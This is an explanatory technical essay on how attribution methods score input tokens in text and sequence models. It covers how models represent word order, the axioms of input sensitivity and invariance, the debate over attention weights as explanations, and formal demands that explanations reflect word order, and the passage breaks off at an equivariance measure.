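# Word order and input sensitivity in explanations of text and sequence models

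## Sequence models and the scores that explain them

A sequence model takes an ordered list of items as input, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a heart monitor. Language models, translation systems and classifiers that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable are all sequence models. Before any of them can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The model uses these vectors to compute its output, such as a score for "this review is favourable" or a probability for each possible next word.

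An attribution method takes one such output and gives each input token a number for its contribution to it. For the review "thin plot, superb acting", a method might give "superb" +1.8, "thin" −0.9 and the other two words almost nothing. People use these numbers to find out why a model made a mistake, or to catch one that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. But the meaning of a sentence also depends on word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words and mean different things. Whether one number per word can reflect the effect of order depends first on whether and how the model uses it.

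### How a model represents order

Recurrent networks, the older approach, read the tokens one at a time. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector that serves as its running memory, and computes each new state from the previous state and the current token: $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Many of the older experiments on explanations use the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to add.

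*Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) points out that recurrent models get word order from their sequential structure, so they need no extra signal for it. For example, a recurrent network's state might be a single number that starts at zero and follows the rule $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. The inputs 1 and then 2 lead to 2.5, while 2 and then 1 lead to 2. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, the network just adds up its inputs, and both orders give 3. So a recurrent network can depend on order but doesn't have to, and the same is true of every other design below.

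Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with step-by-step reading. Their transformer handles all the tokens of the input at once, by self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and uses the weights to add up the values. The sum is what that token passes on:

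$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

This formula does not use the tokens' positions. Each weight depends on two tokens' vectors and on the set of tokens present, and the order of the terms does not change a weighted sum. The new vector for "dog" is therefore the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The next layer receives the same vectors for both sentences, so its outputs match too. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves by this induction over layers that reordering the input reorders the output vectors in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, a property called permutation equivariance. If a classifier then averages the vectors to get one score for the sentence,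 the score is exactly the same for any order of the words, which is called permutation invariance.

The usual remedy is positional encoding, which gives the transformer each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines of the position, at different frequencies, to every embedding, so that "dog" in first place enters the network as a different vector from "dog" in third. BERT-type models, which learn by filling in blanked-out words, commonly learn their position vectors from data instead. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key inside the attention layers by an angle proportional to the position, which makes their dot product depend on the distance between the two tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama, Qwen and Gemma among the model families that relied on rotary encoding.

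Cirrincione's proof assumes that every token can draw on every other. This is not true of models that generate text, because their causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. The vector for "bites" therefore takes in "dog" in "dog bites man" but "man" in "man bites dog", and from the second layer on, this difference can spread to later tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) measured how well models perform when the mask is their only source of information about word order, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*.

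Researchers trained causal language models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without positional encodings and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model with no encoding reached 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with the best scheme they tried. For a BERT-type model, which has no causal mask, leaving out the encoding raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.18. The causal model without encodings still used word order, since shuffling the tokens before a target token raised its average loss on the target from about 4 to about 11. The researchers conjecture that the causal mask lets the model work out how many tokens precede each one, and therefore each token's position.

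Recurrence has returned in many recent hybrid models, which alternate ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers that have a fixed-size memory. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) calls all such recurrent layers "linear attention". Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights came out in July 2026, has 69 linear attention layers and 24 ordinary attention layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it has no positional encodings anywhere.

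Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, trace the order information in a hybrid's attention layers to the layers in between, which blend each token with its recent predecessors. If a layer averages over a window of 64 tokens, the averages at two neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, and the averages at positions 64 apart share none. Similarity between vectors therefore falls with distance, and attention can detect this. In hybrids of up to 350 million parameters, they found that this bias towards recent tokens was present from the start and grew stronger in training.

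Order can enter a model through an added vector, a rotation, a mask or a recurrent state. Only the added vector is part of the input, which is what most attribution methods score.

### How attribution methods arrive at their scores

Here $f(x)$ is the output being explained and $x_t$ is the vector of the $t$-th token. Many methods first score each number in that vector. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) follow the common practice of adding these scores to get one score for the word.

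The scores that need the least computation come from the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when the input number $x_i$ changes slightly. For a whole word, Arras and colleagues take the squared length of its gradient, which measures the strength of the word's effect but not its direction. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its input number, so a word's score is the dot product $x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f$ and can count for or against the prediction.

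Integrated gradients averages the derivative over many points instead of taking it at one. The points lie on a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as all zeros or a row of mask tokens, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores have a property called completeness: they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output minus the output on the baseline.

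Occlusion blanks out one word at a time, usually by setting the word's vector to zero, and records how far the output drops: $f(x) - f(x_{|x_t=0})$. It needs no derivatives, but a sentence of ten words takes ten extra runs of the model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) blanks out many random subsets of the words and runs the model on each altered sentence. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to sentences closer to the original. A word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

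Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Begin with no words present and add them one by one. Each word gets credit for the change in output at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

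Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of words that arrive before word $i$ in order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The arrival orders are used to divide credit among the words. In the usual application to text, the words that are present keep their places in the sentence, so the model never receives a reordered sentence. A sentence of 20 words already has about a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample.

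Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network by fixed rules. In an ordinary layer, each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, except for small amounts that go to bias terms and to a constant that prevents division by zero. The gates of an LSTM multiply two quantities rather than add them, so they need their own rule. Arras and colleagues compared several, including one that assigns the whole score to the signal and none to the gate.

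Early explanations of transformers directly displayed the attention weights that the model already computes, and a word counted as important if other tokens gave it a large weight. Researchers dispute this reading. The main objection, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction.

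These methods give different scores even for very simple functions. Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each factor one half. Gradient times input and occlusion both give each factor 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the output is 1. The LRP rule for gates gives one factor everything and the other nothing. The scores differ because the methods define "contribution" differently. Such products are common in language. Negation is the obvious example, since "not" flips the sign of something else in the sentence.

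### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. The paper therefore warns against choosing among the many candidate sets of scores for a prediction by how sensible they look.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Dull plot, wooden acting, 2/10" as unfavourable, but learned in training to use only ratings, so that deleting "2/10" removes the label. The correct explanation puts all the weight on "2/10", which looks crude. Almost any reader would be satisfied with an incorrect explanation that highlights "dull" and "wooden".

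Word order makes it easier to mistake an explanation that matches readers' expectations for one that is faithful to the model. Readers know what "not good" means and expect an explanation to treat it as a phrase, but if the model only counts words, such an explanation is unfaithful. Whether scores should respond to word order therefore depends on whether the model does, not on English grammar.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe a large model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the top-scoring words and checking how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

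### A toy model and its order-blind twin

One way to avoid this difficulty is to use a model so small that we can see its whole computation. The toy sentiment model has a vocabulary of three words. On their own, "good" scores +2, "bad" scores −2, and "not" scores 0. The empty input also scores 0. "Not" reverses the score of the word directly after it and otherwise has no effect. So "not good" scores −2, but "good not" scores +2 because no word follows "not".

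Its twin gives −2 whenever "not" and "good" are both present, in whichever order, and otherwise agrees with the first model.

| Input | Toy model | Order-blind twin |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| good | +2 | +2 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| not good | −2 | −2 |
| good not | +2 | −2 |

The twin ignores word order only for "not" and "good". It still scores "not bad" as +2 and "bad not" as −2, as the first model does, so the useful comparisons are those in the table, where the two models differ only on "good not".

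The two models still need different mechanisms. A recurrent network can compute the first model with a running total and one extra bit of memory that records whether the previous word was "not". On the inputs in the table, the twin's output can be computed just from which words are present. A transformer that has no positional encoding or mask and averages its vectors at the end could therefore match the twin on these inputs, but no amount of training would make it match the first model.

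Both models output −2 for "not good", but only one of them depends on word order. An attribution method has to assign scores to "not" and "good" for both models. Must the scores change when a word that the output depends on is replaced with another? Must they also depend on word order wherever the model does?

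## What it means for an explanation to depend on the input

People use "depending on the input" to describe several separate demands on an explanation, and a method can meet one and fail another. If a reviewer replaces "superb" with "dreadful", the explanation's scores for the sentence should presumably change, but perhaps they should stay the same if the new word is "excellent". A word that the model never uses should score zero, whatever the word is. Very small functions are enough to test most of these demands.

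### Change with the input values

The function $f = 3a - 2b$ has gradient (3, −2) at every input. Gradient times input gives the scores (3, 0) at the point (1, 0) and (6, −2) at (2, 1), and each pair of scores adds up to the function's output at that point, 3 for the first and 4 for the second.

The constant gradient correctly gives the output's rate of change, which is the same everywhere for this function. Readers can use it to work out how to raise the output, but not to find out where the present output came from. At (1, 0), for example, $b$ is zero and contributes nothing, yet its gradient is −2. Input sensitivity, the requirement that scores depend on the actual input values wherever the output does, therefore makes sense only for scores that people read as contributions.

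In text, confusing the two questions can make the scores useless. Suppose a classifier computes $f = \sum_t w \cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is the vector for word $t$ and $w$ is a fixed vector. The gradient with respect to every word's vector is then $w$. Its squared length, which Arras and colleagues used as a word score, is the same for "superb", "the" and "plot" in every review. Gradient times input gives $w \cdot x_t$, which is what each word adds to the output. Real networks are not linear, so their gradients do vary with the words, but nothing guarantees that this variation reflects what each word contributes.

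An explanation needs to depend on the input only where the output does. If a classifier has the same vector for "superb" and "excellent", replacing one with the other changes nothing inside the model, so a method whose scores changed would be wrong.

### Sensitivity and its converse

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned part of this into axioms, properties that a method must have for every function and every input. Their first sensitivity axiom says that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The second says that if the function does not depend on a feature, that feature's score must be zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this second axiom "dummy".

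Their test case for the first axiom is $f = \min(x, 1)$. With 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the output rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ must get some credit. But the function is flat beyond 1, so the gradient at 2 and gradient times input are both 0. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the whole line from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

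A sentiment classifier's output also flattens out, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A review with a dozen favourable words may sit on the flat part, where each word's gradient is close to zero even though the words together account for the whole prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME is not guaranteed to pass the test either, because its altered sentences may all stay on the flat part. Integrated gradients always passes. It gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, and its scores must add up to the change in output, so if only one feature differs, that feature gets the whole change.

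The first axiom is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only when one word differs from the baseline, and a real sentence differs from an empty baseline in every word. In the toy sentiment model, "not good" scores −2, "good" alone +2, and "not" alone 0. The Shapley calculation gives "good" +2 when it is added first and −2 when it is added second, an average of zero. It gives "not" 0 or −4, an average of −2. So "good" gets a score of zero, although deleting it from "not good" would change the output from −2 to 0. This does not break the axiom, since two words differ from the baseline. The zero is an average of two opposite effects and does not mean that "good" played no part.

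Occlusion has a similar gap. If either of two words is enough for a favourable verdict, as in $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at (1, 1), removing just one doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each a score of 1/2.

Even methods that satisfy both axioms can disagree. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ at every point past the baseline on the straight line to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. The axioms rule out the plain gradient as a measure of contribution but still leave many methods to choose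 from.

### A shift that the model cancels

A further demand concerns changes to the input that make no difference to the model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant vector $m$ to every input of a network. If the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, then changing the bias to $b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift exactly:

$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

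The old and new networks have the same weights and give the same output for every example, so their explanations should also match. The researchers named this requirement input invariance.

To see how this can fail, suppose each embedding is a single number, with 0 for "the" and 1 for "good". The model is $f = 3x$, so the outputs are 0 and 3. If we add 10 to every embedding and change the model to $f = 3x - 30$, the outputs are still 0 and 3 and the gradient is still 3. But gradient times input changes from 0 and 3 to 30 and 33, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, so "the" now looks almost as important as "good".

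Kindermans and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. Their raw gradients were identical, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all gave different explanations for the two networks. Integrated gradients from a black image gave the same explanation for both, because the value for black shifted with the inputs, from 0 to −1.

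Next they added a picture of checkered boxes instead of a uniform shift. This time integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the boxes appeared in the explanations. One method, PatternAttribution, was unaffected because it computes its reference point from how the data vary, which compensates for any constant shift.

A good reply to this is that a baseline is also an input, so it should shift like every other input. If the baseline becomes $x' + m$, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so does every gradient on the line between them. Integrated gradients then gives the same scores for any shift, patterned or not. In the checkerboard test, the black baseline stayed uniform while all the other images gained boxes. In the two-word example, using the embedding of "the" as the baseline gives scores of 0 and 3 both before and after the shift. But the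 reply assumes that we can identify which input represents "nothing there".

Black is at least a reasonable baseline for photographs, but word embeddings have no natural zero. Training sets their coordinates, and in an LSTM every use of an embedding goes through a linear step with a bias. Adding the same vector to every word's embedding and adjusting the biases to compensate would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but the point that used to be the zero vector would no longer be at zero.

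Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless recommend the all-zero vector for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They accept that it is not a valid input, since no word has that embedding. Their argument depends on where training usually puts the vectors, so it would not hold for a copy of the model with shifted embeddings.

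They also advise checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero. This works well in the one-number example, where after the shift the check rejects 0, which gives an output of −30, and accepts 10. With hundreds of dimensions, a great many vectors pass the check. Other common baselines are the mask token, the token for unknown words and the average embedding. Sarpong and Commey add random training examples and, for sentences, paraphrases. Each baseline gives a word's contribution relative to something different, so the scores mean little unless their author states which baseline was used.

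### Consistency across models and inputs

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ inside. Sundararajan and colleagues require that such networks get identical scores, and call this implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function that the network computes. LRP does not satisfy it, since under the rule that gives a gate no credit, two networks that both compute $x_1 x_2$ can get opposite scores if one uses $x_1$ as the gate and the other uses $x_2$.

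Whether this counts against LRP depends on what people want explained. The output depends on the words in the same way in both networks, so scores meant to explain that dependence should be the same too. But the networks work differently, so scores meant to explain how each one arrives at its output may legitimately differ.

Two trained networks almost never behave identically, so experiments use networks that behave similarly. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested an LSTM, a transformer and a QRNN, a faster kind of recurrent network. They trained a smaller copy to imitate each network, a procedure called distillation, and compared the scores that a saliency method gave for the original and the copy. The transformer's copy had 4 layers instead of 16, and each recurrent network's copy had one layer fewer than the original.

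They also compared scores for similar inputs. One pair begins "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The model predicts a feminine pronoun next in both cases, presumably for the same reason, so corresponding words should get similar scores. A second dataset tests whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only gender or only number, to keep out other influences.

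They compared three methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores for cases where the model predicted the expected form. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale.

| Model and method | Similar inputs, number | Similar inputs, gender | Smaller model, number | Smaller model, gender |
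|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| QRNN, gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
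| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

No method did best everywhere. SmoothGrad was the most consistent for the transformer but mostly the least consistent for the QRNN. The more plausible method was also not always the more consistent one. For the LSTM on the number task, the test of plausibility was whether the highest-scoring noun agreed with the model's prediction. SmoothGrad passed 95% of the time and gradient times input only 30%, yet SmoothGrad was slightly less consistent across similar sentences.

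A low correlation does not show that the method is at fault, because the model may treat "nun" and "woman" differently, and a copy with a quarter of the layers may compute the same predictions differently. A high correlation does not show that a method is faithful either, since a method that scored every word by its position in the sentence, without using the model, would get 1.00 in every column.

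### Dependence on the trained weights

One way to detect such a method is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. If the new scores look much like the originals, the original scores cannot have come from what the model learned in training. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods.

For $f = 3a - 2b$, randomising the weights might give $f = 0.4a + 1.1b$. The gradient changes from (3, −2) to (0.4, 1.1), as it should. A method that scores words by their rarity or position would give the same scores as before, so it would fail the test.

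The check can show that a method uses the weights, but a method that passes may still use them incorrectly. Suppose a faulty program computes the gradient but attaches each score to the wrong input, giving (−2, 3) for the trained model and (1.1, 0.4) for the random one. Its scores are wrong for both models, yet they depend on the weights as strongly as the correct scores do.

A partial similarity is also hard to interpret. The hybrid models that Dawes and colleagues studied were biased towards recent tokens before training. An accurate explanation of such a model might well favour recent tokens whether its weights are trained or random.

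### The hard case of attention weights

Attention weights appeal as explanations because they depend on both the input and the trained parameters, and the model uses them. However, the softmax function gives every token a weight above zero, even a token that has no effect on the output. Attention weights therefore satisfy the first axiom trivially and break the converse sensitivity axiom whenever the input contains such a token.

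A weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value it multiplies. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the sum. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, with one ninth of the weight.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of each word's importance. Their main model was an LSTM that read the text in both directions, with an attention layer that combined the resulting vectors into one. They ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by the effect of leaving each word out. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the attention ranking agreed only weakly with the gradient ranking (0.37) and the leave-one-out ranking (about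 0.30). On a task that sorted newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, its agreement with the gradient ranking was around 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings mostly agreed better with each other than with the attention ranking.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else in the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for the most different set of weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put a large weight on "waste", but a different set of weights highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. They argued that the two words cannot both be the reason for the prediction. The one clear exception was a model that recognised diabetes from hospital notes. Changing its weights did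 change the output, probably because a few specific words are enough to identify the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had made up a new set for each text, separately from the parameters that normally compute the weights. Showing that another explanation exists also does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. With all weights fixed to be equal, the F1 score on the hockey and baseball task fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. If a model does equally well without attention, we learn little about attention in general by changing the attention weights.

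For a fairer test, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as before. On IMDb, the second model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale that runs to about 0.69.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a second model that were trained to differ from the LSTM's.

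This is good evidence that the trained weights pick out words that help to predict the label, but weaker evidence about why the LSTM made a given prediction, because another network made the predictions in this test. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible one or a faithful one, and that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account.

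Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights identify the vectors that matter to the rest of the model, whatever those vectors contain. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that used attention to combine sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Redundancy probably explains part of this, as in the $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ example.

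They therefore kept removing items, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed, and compared this with removing items in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In all 16 of their models that mixed context into the vectors first, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

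Jain and Wallace had found the same pattern. With a simpler model that did not mix the words before the attention layer, agreement between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. So attention weights are a better guide when each vector still represents one word. After a recurrent network has processed the sentence, the vector at "was" may contain much of the model's information about "waste", so a large weight on that vector does not mean that the word "was" mattered. Transformers mix their vectors again in every layer, so the problem should be worse there.

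### From weights to contributions

The missing vector sizes are easier to correct for than the mixing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) takes each token's value vector after its final transformation, multiplies it by the attention weight and measures the length of the result. In the example above, this replaces the weights 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.09 and 0.5.

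Earlier work had found that BERT often puts very large attention weights on the special marker that separates two passages of text, which seemed odd because the marker has no content. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it adds little. They interpret this as a way for an attention head to do nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while the weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

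These lengths are a clear improvement on bare weights, but they describe one attention head, or at most one layer, rather than the model's prediction. They also have no direction, so two tokens that contribute +5 and −5 both look important even though their contributions cancel.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how attention and gradients are related in a transformer with one layer and a linear output. With a single head, the output is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of token $t$ and $u_t$ is the effect of its value on the output. A small change to a token can act in two ways. It can change $u_t$, which changes the output at the rate $\alpha_t$. It can also change how well the token's key matches the query, and so move attention towards or away from it. If $s_t$ is the score that goes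 into the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\,(u_t - f)$$

In the running example, $f$ is 0.59. Raising the first token's score changes the output at a rate of 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.59) = −0.44, because it draws attention away from the more valuable token. Raising the second token's score changes it by +0.44. The theorem combines both effects in the gradient with respect to the token's vector:

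$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(u_t - f)\,W_k^\top q$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the length of a key. A model with several heads averages this expression over them.

Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so we should expect some correlation between attention and gradients. But the gradient also includes the output layer, which the attention weights leave out, and it can point against the prediction, while an attention weight is always positive. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed their gradients, which removes the second term. This may help explain why attention and gradients agreed so well in their simpler model.

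Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar result for LIME. In long texts, a token's LIME score is roughly proportional to its weight times its value, minus the same product for the token that replaces it. If the replacement would have contributed as much, the score is close to zero, so LIME also depends on a baseline.

They conclude that gradients and LIME can reveal more than attention weights alone. The formulas support this for their model, though the proofs cover only one layer. They also describe a 2021 objection by Neely and colleagues, who argued that agreement between methods is not a test of quality unless the correct explanation is known. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first argument, since gradients may also be wrong, but it does not affect their experiments with altered attention weights.

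*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a newer language model that was told not to use a certain word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. Attention to "do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The study describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, which does not directly show what information the model uses.

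*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of message inserted into a model's context, in 36 matched cases. The message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only message that had an effect received less attention. Both studies averaged over attention heads, which could hide one head that mattered, and these comparisons did not test the effect of changing the weights. They are consistent with the 2019 results but add little to them.

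Attention weights also cover less of some current models than they did of BERT. For example, most of the attention layers in Kimi K3 are linear and have no softmax weights to display.

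## What it means for an explanation to reflect word order

Scores that change with the words may still ignore their order. Asking an explanation to "reflect word order" may mean any of three things: the scores should change when reordering the words changes the model's behaviour, the explanation should state how much of the prediction comes from word order, or the method should not favour certain positions in the sentence without a reason in the model. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

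### Three demands

Let $x$ be a sentence of $n$ words, $f(x)$ the model's output and $E(f,x)$ the explanation's list of scores, one for each position. For a reordering $p$ of the words, let $px$ be the reordered sentence and $pE(f,x)$ the original scores after each has moved with its word. The model ignores order if $f(py) = f(y)$ for every reordering $p$ of every input $y$, including inputs in which blanks replace some words.

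Order response requires the scores to move with their words if the model ignores order, and to do something else if the output changes:

$$f \text{ ignores order} \;\Rightarrow\; E(f,px) = pE(f,x)$$

$$f(px) \neq f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; E(f,px) \neq pE(f,x)$$

Order attribution requires a separate quantity $O(f,x)$ for the arrangement, which must be zero if the model ignores order. A simple candidate is the output minus the average output over all arrangements of the same words:

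$$O(f,x) = f(x) - \frac{1}{n!}\sum_p f(px)$$

The toy sentiment model gives −2 for "not good" and +2 for "good not", so the average is 0 and $O$ is −2 for "not good". Its order-blind twin gives −2 for both, so $O$ is 0. This candidate is crude because $O$ can also be 0 when order affects the output. If the toy model adds up its word scores in longer inputs, "good bad not" scores 0 and the average over its six arrangements is 0, so $O$ is 0, although the scores of those arrangements range from −4 to +4.

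Absence of position bias requires that no place in the sentence attract higher or lower scores when the model has no such preference. For a model that ignores order, the average score at place $k$,

$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_p E_k(f,px),$$

should be the same for every $k$. This follows automatically if scores move with their words, because over all the reorderings each word stands in each place equally often. The reverse does not hold. A method that adds random noise to its scores favours no place on average, but its scores do not move cleanly with the words.

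A model that depends on word order may rely more on tokens in some positions, and an accurate explanation should show this. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) try to separate this reliance from bias introduced by the explanation method. They train classifiers on random sequences with random labels, so that position carries no information, and count how often the top-scoring token falls at each position. An uneven count can still come from the model, so they also compare methods on the same model, reasoning that all methods would show the same bias if the model were its only source. This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because methods that define "contribution" differently may reflect the same reliance to different degrees.

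### What completeness guarantees

Completeness is enough to secure the second half of order response, because it fixes the sum of the scores at $f(x) - f(x')$ for a baseline $x'$. If the method uses the same baseline for both sentences, or if reordering the baseline leaves its output unchanged, then

$$\sum_i E_i(f,px) - \sum_i E_i(f,x) = f(px) - f(x).$$

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give words scores that sum to the difference between the model's output and a fixed baseline output. If reordering the words changes the output, at least one word's score must therefore change, because moving the same scores to new positions would leave their sum unchanged. Occlusion lacks this guarantee because its scores have no fixed sum.

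The guarantee doesn't cover which scores change, or whether they change for a good reason. For example, a rule that gives the whole of $f(x) - f(x')$ to whichever word comes first is complete, so it responds every time reordering changes the output. But it assigns credit by position alone, so even if the model ignores order, the rule gives all the credit to "superb" in one arrangement and to "the" in another, which violates the first half of order response.

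### Models that ignore order

The first half of order response is a case of equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the explanation in the same way. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure it by comparing the scores of the reordered sentence with the old scores moved along with their words:

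$$\text{Equiv}(E,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G} \cos\big(E(f,px),\; pE(f,x)\big)$$

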